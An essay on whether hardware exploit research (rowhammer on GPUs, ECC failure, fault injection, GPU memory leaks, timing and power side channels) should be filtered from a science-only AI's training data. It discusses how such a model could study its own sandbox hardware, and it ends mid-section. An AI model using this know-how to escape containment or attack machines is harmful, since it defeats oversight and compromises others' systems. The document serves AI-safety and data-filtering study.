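# Should research on hardware exploits and side channels be filtered from a scientific AI's training data?

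## Why a science-only AI raises the question

A science-only model is an AI trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. Its training text excludes novels, news and conversations. The idea comes from AI safety research and is appealing because a model that knows little about people should be bad at deceiving them. Such a model would still know a great deal about computers, and some published engineering research describes physical ways to make computers fail or leak information. Should developers remove that research from the training text? If they did, would the model still be competent in electronics and computer engineering?

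### The STEM AI proposal

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares ways of building advanced AI safely with existing machine learning methods. In one of them, "STEM AI", the developer would train a model "purely on abstract science, engineering, and/or mathematics problems". The developer would then use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what goes on inside a neural network, to check that the model isn't reasoning about anything outside those problems.

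The description mentions problems but doesn't specify any body of text. A developer who wanted broad engineering competence today would most likely train the model on papers, textbooks and patents, and this reading would bring hardware attacks into the training data.

Hubinger took the motive from *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay from the previous year in which Kumar and Garrabrant asked researchers to put more effort into AI that works without models of human thought and preference. Their main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers test it on invented data, and its designs look good and come with supporting arguments. Their appearance is fair evidence that they are good if the AI has no model of what people approve of, but if it has one, the designs may only be good at winning approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies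 past exam papers instead of the material, which makes the student's marks a poorer measure of knowledge. They also say that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", and that a bug in a system with accurate models of people is therefore more likely to produce something manipulative.

They admit that the separation is hard to achieve. A transit system is for people, so the task contains information about them, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. In a reply to the blog version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, one reader went further and conjectured that valuable science requires a human perspective, so a STEM AI that didn't model people would be bad at science. The machine learning progress on protein folding that Hubinger could already point to in 2020 is some evidence against the strong form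 of this conjecture. But protein folding is one narrow problem, so it doesn't settle whether a model could be good at science in general without modeling people.

### Hubinger's own doubts

Hubinger was not especially confident in the proposal. He judges each of the paper's eleven approaches partly on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether people would like the result if a model pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that pursues that objective.

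Hubinger thinks STEM AI is probably not outer aligned. The best possible solver of scientific problems would have instrumental goals, which are goals useful for almost any other purpose, such as acquiring resources. These would put it at odds with people, and restricting its subject matter does not remove them. Hubinger hopes that developers could prevent this behaviour in practice, and that the absence of human models would make it easier to prevent.

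Explaining the inner alignment problem requires one more term, "mesa-optimizer". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of the network. Sometimes the trained network runs a search of its own when in use, for instance by comparing plans, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

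A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Suppose a developer rewards a program for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The program might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, it may then navigate competently to the furniture instead of the door.

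A STEM AI model that considers only things inside its sandbox could still create other models that consider things outside it. Hubinger saw two possible responses to this problem. A developer could try to prevent mesa-optimizers from forming at all, or accept them and ensure that each one is myopic, meaning that it picks its outputs by some fixed standard without considering their later consequences. The paper leaves unclear which response is right, or whether either would work.

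Hubinger thought a STEM AI might bring enormous economic benefits and help cure major illnesses. But it could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety depends on its not thinking about humans. It might therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without matching progress in safety.

### The computer as a permitted subject

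Those doubts would apply even if the model never read about electronics, but the choice of subjects adds a simpler one. Electronics and computer engineering are engineering by any ordinary definition, and they describe the machine that runs the model, including its processors, memory chips and power supply. "Sandbox" can mean a limit on the subjects the model studies or a limit on what it can affect. Computer hardware is a permitted subject under the first limit, and the second limit is built from it. The model could therefore study its own container in detail without leaving the permitted subjects, and a transparency tool that looked for off-topic thinking would find none.

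Limiting what an AI learns about human psychology, the original motive for training it only on science, gives less protection against hardware attacks than against other threats. Kumar and Garrabrant write that a good psychological model makes it easier to break into supposedly secure systems, because it helps predict what people will overlook. That is true of much hacking, but attacks on hardware depend more on the physics of the device, which a science-only model would be good at.

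*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a 2019 blog post, proposes AI systems that don't know which machine is their own. Such a system could learn from the news that an AI project is using a certain supercomputer in Mexico and never conclude that it is that project. A critic replied that nobody knows how to build a system with this gap, and that a system that predicts the world well has reason to work out that it is part of the world. The critic's argument seems stronger, but whether a model knows which machine is its own probably matters less for hardware than for other worries, because knowledge of how memory chips fail applies to a machine whether or not the model identifies it as its own. A human user could also use that knowledge to attack somebody else's computer.

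The research at issue falls into four bodies:

- Rowhammer is a fault in memory chips in which heavy use of one row of cells changes bits in nearby rows, and *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (2026) treats it as one form of a wider problem called read disturbance.
- GPU memory leakage occurs when data that one program leaves in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which most large AI models run, becomes readable to another program.
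- Fault injection means causing a chip to compute wrongly by disturbing it or its surroundings, and *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists changes in voltage, clock speed and temperature among the usual means, along with electromagnetic pulses and lasers.
- Covert channels across air gaps carry information between a cooperating sender and receiver when one of the computers has no network connection, using physical signals that in the survey by *SmartAttack* (2025) include radio emissions, light, magnetic fields, vibration and heat.

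Research on hardware exploits and side channels is published in mainstream venues. The 2014 paper that made rowhammer public appeared at ISCA, one of the main computer architecture conferences, and later work has come out at major security conferences. A developer who collects the computer engineering literature will therefore collect much of this research without trying to.

### Pretraining, filtering and fine-tuning

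To keep such research away from a language model, a developer has to filter it out before training begins, by removing chosen texts or parts of texts from the corpus. The corpus is the very large body of text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Most of what the model knows comes from this stage. Fine-tuning comes later and trains the model further on a much smaller set of data, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests.

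A training corpus is far too large for people to read, so software does the sorting. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon, and their fullest design has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of suspect terms and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. In the second, a small language model, which the researchers trained on examples labelled by experts, classifies the remaining documents by their content. The word list needs less computation and handles most of the corpus, so the model processes only the flagged documents.

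Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, divide a model's abilities into a forget domain, which it should lack, and a retain domain, which it should keep. In their experiments the forget domain is medicine and the retain domain includes biology. Roughly, the filter would remove a text on how to treat heart failure but keep one on how heart muscle contracts. They picked medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. For a science-only model, the proposed forget domain would be the four bodies of hardware research, and the retain domain would be the rest of science and engineering, with electronics and computer engineering most at risk of damage.

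Rathi and Radford note that most of the leading AI companies already do some basic filtering for safety. Applying it to a subject so close to one the model is built for would be unusual.

### How near existing models come

Today's general models are far from science-only. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) observe that modern language models are closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or through other models' output. Fine-tuning such a model on physics would not make it science-only. Rathi and Radford argue, based on many failed attempts, that abilities learned in pretraining are extremely hard to remove afterwards. A developer would have to pretrain a new model on a different corpus.

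Talkie shows that this is possible. Levine and colleagues trained the model, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on English text from before 1931. Its training data is close to the reverse of a science-only corpus, since it includes many newspapers and etiquette manuals and predates digital computers. Talkie also shows how hard it is to keep a corpus clean. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch later text, but talkie can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

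If the test for a science-only AI is that its training data contains nothing about people, the nearest real examples are probably the protein and genome models that biologists use. These are trained on sequences of amino acids or DNA bases and don't need any text about people. Developers have already filtered the training data of some of these models for safety reasons. But this kind of data contains nothing about computers either, so the question of filtering hardware research doesn't arise until a developer wants a single model that can also do engineering, which requires training on text.

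Several models have learned mainly from scientific text. *Galactica* (2022) describes a large language model trained on a curated scientific corpus, while its rivals relied on uncurated web pages. In a test on equations, the model scored 68.2 percent, against 49.0 percent for GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known general model. The small models in *SciTBERT* (2026) learned from papers, patents and educational web pages. Neither project tried to exclude material about people, and Galactica's tests include medical questions.

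Gupta (2026) comes closer to what Hubinger described. Using two GPUs, Gupta trained a model of 1.36 billion parameters on papers from the preprint server arXiv in mathematics, computer science, some branches of theoretical physics and parts of statistics. The base model could not follow instructions or hold a conversation, so the plan added question-and-answer and chat data after pretraining, which reintroduces information about people. The model is far too small to be dangerous, but its permitted subjects include all of arXiv's computer science section, which covers human-computer interaction, hardware architecture and computer security. Gupta filtered out withdrawn papers, very short documents, text in other languages and anything from before 2000, but did not screen for hazardous content. A 2023 retrospective on rowhammer, which *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* cites, is on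 arXiv and falls within Gupta's limits on subject and date.

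## Errors caused through physics

### How a memory chip loses a bit

Research on rowhammer starts from the ordinary engineering of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which computers use as their main memory and graphics cards carry in variant forms. Each cell in a DRAM chip stores a bit as electric charge in a capacitor so small that it holds its charge only briefly. In the simplest arrangement, a full capacitor means 1 and an empty one means 0. The cells sit in rows and columns. To read even one bit, the chip has to activate the whole row, which means opening it and copying it into a row buffer, a strip of amplifiers that senses and restores the charge in each cell.

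Charge also leaks out of the cells when nothing is reading them. The memory therefore has to refresh each row, reading it and writing it back, before any cell loses so much charge that its bit can't be read reliably. GDDR6, the memory on many workstation graphics cards, refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

The refresh interval is safe only if cells leak charge at a predictable rate, and rowhammer occurs because the rate also depends on activity in neighbouring rows. Activating a row changes the voltage on the wire that runs along it, which slightly disturbs the charge in adjacent rows. The next refresh normally restores that charge. But if a program makes the chip activate one row many thousands of times between two refreshes, the charge in a weak cell nearby can change enough that the chip reads a 0 as a 1, or a 1 as a 0. Computers keep programs apart by checking which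 addresses each one may use, but these checks don't prevent the error, because the program accesses only its own addresses.

In the 2014 paper that made rowhammer public, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules, the small circuit boards that carry a computer's memory chips. The modules came from three major manufacturers and used DDR3, the standard of the time. Kim and colleagues caused errors in 110 of them (85 percent). The weakest cells flipped after about 139,000 activations.

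Newer memory chips need far fewer row activations to flip a bit, because their cells are smaller and closer together. Hu, Brown and colleagues cite minimum counts in *GDDRHammer* of 10,000 for DDR4, the successor to DDR3, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, which is common in phones. In their own tests, the median was around 11,000 on most of the graphics cards.

Refreshing memory more often is not an easy fix. A bank, which is a section of the chip that can have one row open at a time, needs about 45 nanoseconds between activations, so 11,000 activations take roughly half a millisecond. To refresh every row sooner than that, the memory would have to refresh more than sixty times as often as it does now, leaving no time for other work. Manufacturers instead use target row refresh, which detects unusually busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers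 have repeatedly bypassed it since 2020.

### Bit flips on graphics cards

For a decade, almost all of this work was on CPU memory. Graphics cards looked harder to attack because their memory responds about four times more slowly, refreshes at least as often, and has an undocumented layout.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first rowhammer errors on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. They tested four of the card's 384 memory banks and found eight bit flips.

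A single bit flip can ruin a neural network if it hits the right bit. The researchers tested five image-recognition models that store each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, an exponent (a power of two) and a fraction. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips they tried hit that bit. In the most damaging attempts, these flips cut the models' average accuracy from 71 percent to less than 0.1 percent. The other two flips hit the fraction and made almost no difference.

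The attack required a program running on the same card as the victim's model, with error-correcting memory (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair some errors. NVIDIA responded by advising owners to turn ECC on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

In April 2026, three further attacks went from damaging data to taking over the computer. All three targeted page tables, the records that map the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory. A flipped bit in a page table can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else.

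- Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used an A6000 to read secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and to leak a language model's weights. They also gained root access, meaning full control of the operating system, on the host computer. This worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach.
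- *GDDRHammer* describes an attack that could read and write all of the host's memory.
- Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, gained root access too, and extended the effect to the GeForce RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. They found 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

GDDRHammer and GeForge, unlike GPUBreach, reached the host only with the IOMMU off, which is a common default on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. All three attacks also needed ECC off, another common setting. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies renting out cards with ECC off by default.

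Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence of how widespread the weakness is, having tested 25 cards where earlier work had tested one. They found flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards and on none of eight cards from Ada, NVIDIA's next generation. The affected cards had between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, although they were all the same model and all had Samsung memory, so a result from one card is a poor guide to another, even of the same model.

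The vendors' reaction to GPUBreach was muted. The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 bounty, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing security notice. Google does not make the cards, so the bounty is probably not a good measure of the flaw's severity.

### How error correction works, and how it fails

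ECC was the main defence against all four of these attacks. A small example shows what it can and cannot do. Suppose the memory has to protect four data bits, a, b, c and d, with the values 1, 0, 1 and 1. It places them in three overlapping groups:

- group 1 contains a, b and c
- group 2 contains a, b and d
- group 3 contains a, c and d

The memory adds a check bit to each group, set so that the group holds an even number of 1s. Here the check bits are 0, 0 and 1. A final check bit, which is 0, makes the number of 1s even across all eight bits.

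When the data is read back, the hardware counts again. If only b has flipped, groups 1 and 2 have odd counts and group 3 is still even. Only b belongs to groups 1 and 2 but not 3, so the hardware knows which bit to repair. With more flips, the counts become ambiguous or misleading:

| Bits that flip | Groups with an odd count | Count over all eight bits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Even | Returns 1011, which is correct |
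| b | 1 and 2 | Odd | Repairs b and returns 1011 |
| b and c | 2 and 3 | Even | Detects an error but cannot locate it |
| b, c and the final check bit | 2 and 3 | Odd | "Repairs" d, which was correct, and returns 1100 |

In the last row, the three flips leave the same traces as a single flip in d. The hardware changes a correct bit, reports a successful repair and returns data with three errors. Engineers call this silent data corruption. With more check bits, it would take more flips to cause this failure, but any code with a fixed number of check bits fails once enough bits flip together.

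NVIDIA's workstation cards appear to use a larger code of the same type, with one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. It corrects one flipped bit in each block and detects two, but may give a wrong result for three or more. The check bits take up about 6 percent of the memory, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3 to 10 percent in machine learning programs. These losses help explain why many owners leave ECC off.

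Earlier attacks caused 16 to 758 flips per gigabyte, so few that two would rarely fall in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with ECC off. Across the four cards, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of those with three.

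They then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other cards didn't offer that option. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets it, which is enough to deny others use of the card. The researchers also gained root access to the host. One case of silent corruption allowed this even with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, errors that ECC detected could also allow it, because the card keeps running for a few milliseconds after detecting one. The preparation took about four days on a card they had to themselves.

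Some press accounts differ from the paper. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports one forced reset every two hours, half the rate in the paper.

Lin and colleagues also compared the five attacks by the number of flips on an A6000, taking the older figures from the papers that first reported them:

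| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | What the researchers achieved | ECC during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image models | Off |
| GeForge | 18 | Root access, IOMMU off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root access, IOMMU on | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to all host memory, IOMMU off | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root access, IOMMU on | On |

*GPUThor* reports in its abstract at least 500 times more flips than before, but the comparison with GDDRHammer reaches 500 only by comparing the most vulnerable A5000 with an A6000. The ratio between the two A6000 figures is about 150. Even that number is approximate because cards of the same model vary so much, though this variation is much too small to explain the whole increase.

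### Memory with no flips so far

Lin and colleagues found no flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30. The A30 uses HBM2, a form of high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips on top of one another and is generally used in data-centre processors for AI. *GPUHammer* likewise reports no flips on an A100, which uses HBM2e, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

Nobody seems to know why these cards resisted. Their cells may need more activations to flip, or their built-in defences may work differently. Some newer memory also corrects errors inside the chip, which would hide single-bit flips from researchers. The papers also differ on what memory the Ada workstation cards carry. *GDDRHammer* calls it GDDR6X, while *GPUThor* treats it as a newer generation of GDDR6.

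High-bandwidth memory is not immune to bit flips. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations. According to *GPUBreach*, NVIDIA's notice suggests that its Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected as well as Ampere. All the workstation cards with known flips are from the Ampere generation.

NVIDIA learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and published new guidance in August. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for science, told its members that the problem had no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) and that rowhammer is a general weakness of DRAM rather than specific to NVIDIA. OSG is right about rowhammer, but owners who followed the earlier advice to rely on ECC now need something stronger, and TechRadar found no patch on the way. The researchers suggest stronger error-correcting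 codes and better defences inside the memory, but these may come too late for existing cards.

### Faults from outside the chip

Rowhammer is a form of fault injection that software alone can carry out. Most other forms need physical access to the device, and many work by using up a circuit's timing margin.

A clock divides a processor's work into steps. At each tick, small stores called registers release their values into chains of logic gates, and at the next tick other registers capture the results. The gates need time to settle, so the circuit computes correctly only if

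T ≥ t_register + t_logic + t_setup

where T is the time between ticks, t_register is the time a register takes to release its value, t_logic is the delay through the slowest chain of gates, and t_setup is how long the result must be steady before the next register captures it. The timing margin is whatever remains of T.

If a chip has one nanosecond between clock ticks and its three delays add up to 0.85 nanoseconds, it has a margin of 0.15 nanoseconds. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so a brief voltage drop that makes everything 20 percent slower increases the delays to 1.02 nanoseconds. The register then captures its input too early and may store a value left over from the previous step. A disturbed clock has the same effect without slowing the gates if a single tick arrives after only 0.8 nanoseconds. The processor usually continues with the wrong value, and may skip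 an instruction or treat a failed password check as successful.

An electromagnetic pulse near the chip induces currents in its wiring, so it can disturb one region without affecting the rest. Strong light on bare silicon frees electric charge, and a transistor that should be off begins to conduct. This can change a stored bit directly, whatever the timing margin. Cosmic rays cause similar errors by accident, so engineers who design satellite electronics study many of the same effects.

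The classic demonstration of what one wrong result can reveal is a mathematical one, published in 1997 by Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults*. Part of the paper covers digital signatures made with RSA. The security of RSA depends on keeping two prime numbers, p and q, secret, while their product N is public. To save time, many devices calculate a signature separately modulo p and modulo q (working with remainders after division by each prime) and then combine the two results.

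If a fault spoils only the half of the calculation that uses q, the correct signature s and the faulty one s′ leave the same remainder when divided by p but different remainders when divided by q. Their difference is therefore a multiple of p but not of q, so the largest number that divides both the difference and N is p. Anyone who has p can work out the private key. The attack works whatever caused the fault. The paper's remedy is for the device to check each signature before releasing it.

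Fault injection also works on chips that run AI. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes a voltage fault on the CMP 170HX, a card that NVIDIA sold for mining cryptocurrency. The card has the same chip design as the A100, a data-centre processor, but NVIDIA had disabled much of the chip and limited the card to 8 gigabytes of memory. After the fault, the card worked as an A100 with 80 gigabytes and ran about 1.2 times as fast as the retail version, because more of its processing units were active. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* values an 80-gigabyte A100 at $20,000. Kate owned the card and could work on it directly, so the fault bypassed a manufacturer's limits on its customers and was not a remote break-in.

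### Existence, susceptibility and exploitation

A filter for this research has to deal with three kinds of content, which differ in how much they help an attacker:

- Existence content establishes that an effect occurs and explains why. Examples are the leakage of charge between rows, the timing inequality, and the fact that three flips can mislead an error-correcting code.
- Susceptibility content measures how strongly a class of devices shows the effect, and under what conditions. The 16 affected cards out of 17 belong here, as do the activation counts for each type of memory.
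- Exploitation content explains how to use the effect against a given target. It includes the patterns of memory access that defeat a particular defence, methods for placing a victim's data where a flip will hit it, and working attack code.

A single paper often contains textbook material, measurements and an attack. *GDDRHammer* explains the basics of DRAM, reports detailed measurements of 25 graphics cards, and sets out a complete attack. The code for both *GDDRHammer* and *GPUBreach* is public. A filter that works on whole papers would have to keep or remove the textbook material and the attack together.

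The boundaries are also less clear than the list suggests. A memory designer needs to know how many activations flip a bit to decide how early a defence must act, and an attacker needs the same number to judge whether an attack is feasible. The RSA result is even harder to classify. It counts as existence content because it is a short proof about remainders that mentions no device, but with it, an attacker targeting an unprotected device needs only a way to cause the fault.

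## Information that leaks from hardware

Rowhammer and fault injection make a machine store or compute something wrong. The rest of the research in question concerns machines that compute correctly and still give information away. This can happen in three ways, which people often run together:

- An isolation failure lets one user read another user's data directly, usually because the machine did not clear some memory before reusing it.
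- A side channel is an unintended physical trace of a computation, such as its timing, power use or radio emission, that reveals information about it.
- A covert channel is a hidden path over which a cooperating sender and receiver pass information.

Suppose Ann and Ben rent time on the same graphics card. If Ben's program finds Ann's data in the card's memory, isolation has failed. If Ben only notices that his own program runs slower whenever Ann's program handles a long document, he has a side channel. If he hides a program in Ann's account that signals to his own by slowing the card in a prearranged pattern of long and short delays, the two programs share a covert channel.

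### Memory that isn't cleared

An operating system normally erases a piece of main memory before giving it to another program, but according to *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024), the software for graphics processors (GPUs) often skips this step. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) describes a shared computing centre that gives each GPU to one user at a time and runs a clearing script after every job, because the GPU does not detect when its user has changed.

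The best-known leak of this kind in AI became public in January 2024. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on affected GPUs, a program could read data the previous program had left in local memory, a small, fast store inside each compute unit. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes each, or about 5.5 megabytes in all. A language model runs as a long series of short GPU programs. The model in the demonstration had about 33 layers, and each left up to 5.5 megabytes behind, for a total of up to 181 megabytes per user question.

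The researchers reconstructed another user's chat almost word for word from these leftovers. They had to run their own program on the same GPU while the victim was using it, and the victim had to be running a model with public weights. They also replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more typical version that made better use of local memory, which made the attack somewhat easier than it would have been on the unmodified software.

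They tested 11 devices from seven vendors, and the vendors' replies filled in some of the gaps:

| Vendor | Affected? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional protective mode, from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes, including the M2 MacBook Air | Fixes in the A17 and M3 processors |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google | Software update in December 2023 |
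| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to the vendors | None needed |
| Intel | Not on the two GPUs tested | No reply |

The remedy is to clear local memory after each program, before another can run. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the original announcement by the security company where both researchers worked, notes that some vendors' products already appeared to do this. AMD's products did not do it reliably. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a fix, a mode that stops programs from using the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. The mode slows some work down and is off unless an administrator turns it on. AMD did not plan to offer it on some older cards until October 2025.

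Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA may have avoided this leak because academics had already published research on similar leaks in its cards. If they are right, publication helped defenders in this case.

As with the RSA result, a reader who understands how LeftoverLocals works can nearly carry out the attack. A competent GPU programmer who learns that a card doesn't clear its local memory knows most of what is needed to steal data from it, and the program that reads the leftover data can be less than ten lines long. Turning that data back into a conversation takes more work. But the knowledge is much less useful to an attacker once owners have installed the fix.

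Similar flaws keep appearing. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* (August 2024) describes leftover image data in registers, reported by researchers at the Technical University of Berlin. AMD was still releasing fixes for some embedded processors in January 2026. In February 2025, AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* described a leak from global memory, the GPU's large main store, through AMD's Linux drivers. The leak did not affect AMD's Instinct data-centre cards. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a 2024 survey, lists several older examples and concludes that clearing memory before reuse usually solves the problem.

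Isolation can also fail in the software that runs a model. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a known flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, to make a model greet one test user by another's name. They then built a system that encrypts each user's data and tracks who owns each part of GPU memory. The system reduced the number of requests a server could handle by at most 5 percent. It does not protect against side channels, which Shi and colleagues treat as a separate problem with its own defences. That seems right, because a machine can control who reads which memory, but any computation still takes time and power, and an observer may be able to measure both.

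### Why time and power depend on the data

The research on timing began with cryptography. Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), considered systems that calculate

R = y^x mod n

where x is the secret key and an eavesdropper may know y and n. A simple program works through the key one bit at a time. It performs a squaring for every bit and an extra multiplication for every bit that is 1. The four-bit key 1011 therefore needs four squarings and three multiplications, while 1000 needs four squarings and only one multiplication. If each operation takes a millisecond, the first key takes seven milliseconds and the second takes five.

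On its own, the total reveals only how many 1s the key contains. Kocher's discovery was that many totals together can reveal the whole key. Multiplications take slightly different times for different numbers, so each total is a sum of small, varying parts:

T = e + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_w

Here e is measurement error and each t is the time for one step. The parts vary almost independently, so their variances add. If someone predicts one step correctly and subtracts its time from every total, the totals become less spread out, whereas a wrong prediction has the opposite effect. In a test on a 120-megahertz Pentium, 250 timings were enough to tell a right guess about a small piece of the key from a wrong one 88 percent of the time.

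Adding random delays is a poor defence because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack that takes 1,000 measurements against a natural variation of 10 milliseconds would take 10 million against random delays with a standard deviation of one second, and each calculation would be several seconds slower. Making every operation take exactly the same time is also hard, because compilers and memory caches introduce timing variations. Kocher preferred blinding, in which the device multiplies its input by a secret random number and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker no longer knows which numbers the device is working on, so can't predict how long any step will take.

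Power use depends on data because a transistor switches when charge moves onto or off its gate, and moving charge draws current. Changing eight wires from 00000000 to 11111111 means charging all eight, whereas changing them to 00000001 means charging only one. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) measured such differences on smart cards. In one set of measurements, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the ordinary variation at that moment. Averaging made the bit's effect visible, because random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. Averaging 10,000 measurements reduces the noise to a hundredth.

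Kocher told GCN (2008), a government computing magazine, that the technique was like finding a safe's combination by listening to its clicks. By 1999 the three researchers had extracted keys from almost 50 products. The method requires measuring a device's power supply, so an attacker must get close to the equipment, but suitable instruments cost less than $400. The researchers also noted that an ordinary AM radio could pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices.

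### A side channel in AI hardware

Newer chips save energy by switching off idle parts, a technique called power gating. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) examined the matrix-multiplication unit in some Intel server processors. After the unit had been idle for a while, a single instruction to it could take up to 20,000 clock cycles longer than usual. A program on the same processor core can time its own instructions and infer how recently another program used the unit.

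This can reveal facts about a model's training data if the model sometimes skips part of its calculation. "Early-exit" models, for example, stop calculating once they are confident. Models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so the unit tends to go idle sooner on those examples. Using an early-exit version of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, Kalyanapu and colleagues could tell whether an example had been in the training data 81 percent of the time.

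That figure would be less impressive if few of the candidates were training examples. The attack recognised 78 percent of the training examples but also wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others. If 100 out of 10,000 candidate documents had been in the training data, it would flag 78 of them along with 1,584 that had not, and fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. The attack was far more accurate on an early-exit image model, where it wrongly flagged only about half a percent of unseen examples.

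NC State's press release *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* calls this the first hardware flaw to compromise the privacy of AI users. The claim should be read narrowly, since LeftoverLocals had exposed a user's chat the year before. This attack was new in that it infers facts that are not stored anywhere in the machine. The university also stresses that a real fix requires new hardware, though partial fixes exist. Intel confirmed the finding, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants. Switching the matrix unit off whenever the processor changes programs would also work, but would use 2 to 12 percent more power.

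### A case that tests the definitions

NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a processor to a GPU, is a hard case for the three definitions. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory, and the driver moves busy regions into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. Owners can also divide the GPU into partitions meant to keep customers apart. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that all the partitions share one limited pool of counters. One customer's activity can therefore prevent another's data from moving, and the second customer can detect this by timing the GPU's access to that data.

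The researchers first built a covert channel, in which two of their own programs cooperated to send about 8,500 bits per second across partitions, with 1.5 percent of the bits wrong. They then used the same counters as a side channel against a program that was not cooperating, and correctly identified which of ten programs it was 94 percent of the time. They also used a related delay in the driver to estimate how much text a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

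Nazaraliyev and colleagues say these results break the isolation between partitions, which is true in the broad sense that customers can observe each other's activity. But no customer's data reached anyone else, so this was not an isolation failure as defined above. NVIDIA did not consider it a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that customers who distrust each other don't share NVLink, the connection between the two chips. The researchers replied that their attack does not depend on sharing NVLink.

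The definitions still hold, but they classify how people use a mechanism, not the mechanism itself. LeftoverLocals is another example, since Trail of Bits also used the uncleared memory to pass messages between two cooperating programs. The measurements that explain how the GH200's counters work serve both purposes, so a developer couldn't filter the covert channel out of a paper that reports them and leave the side channel intact. More papers of this kind are coming out, including two from November 2026, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) and *PolicySniff* (2026), which is about inferring the state of an AI agent through a shared GPU.

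### Signals across an air gap

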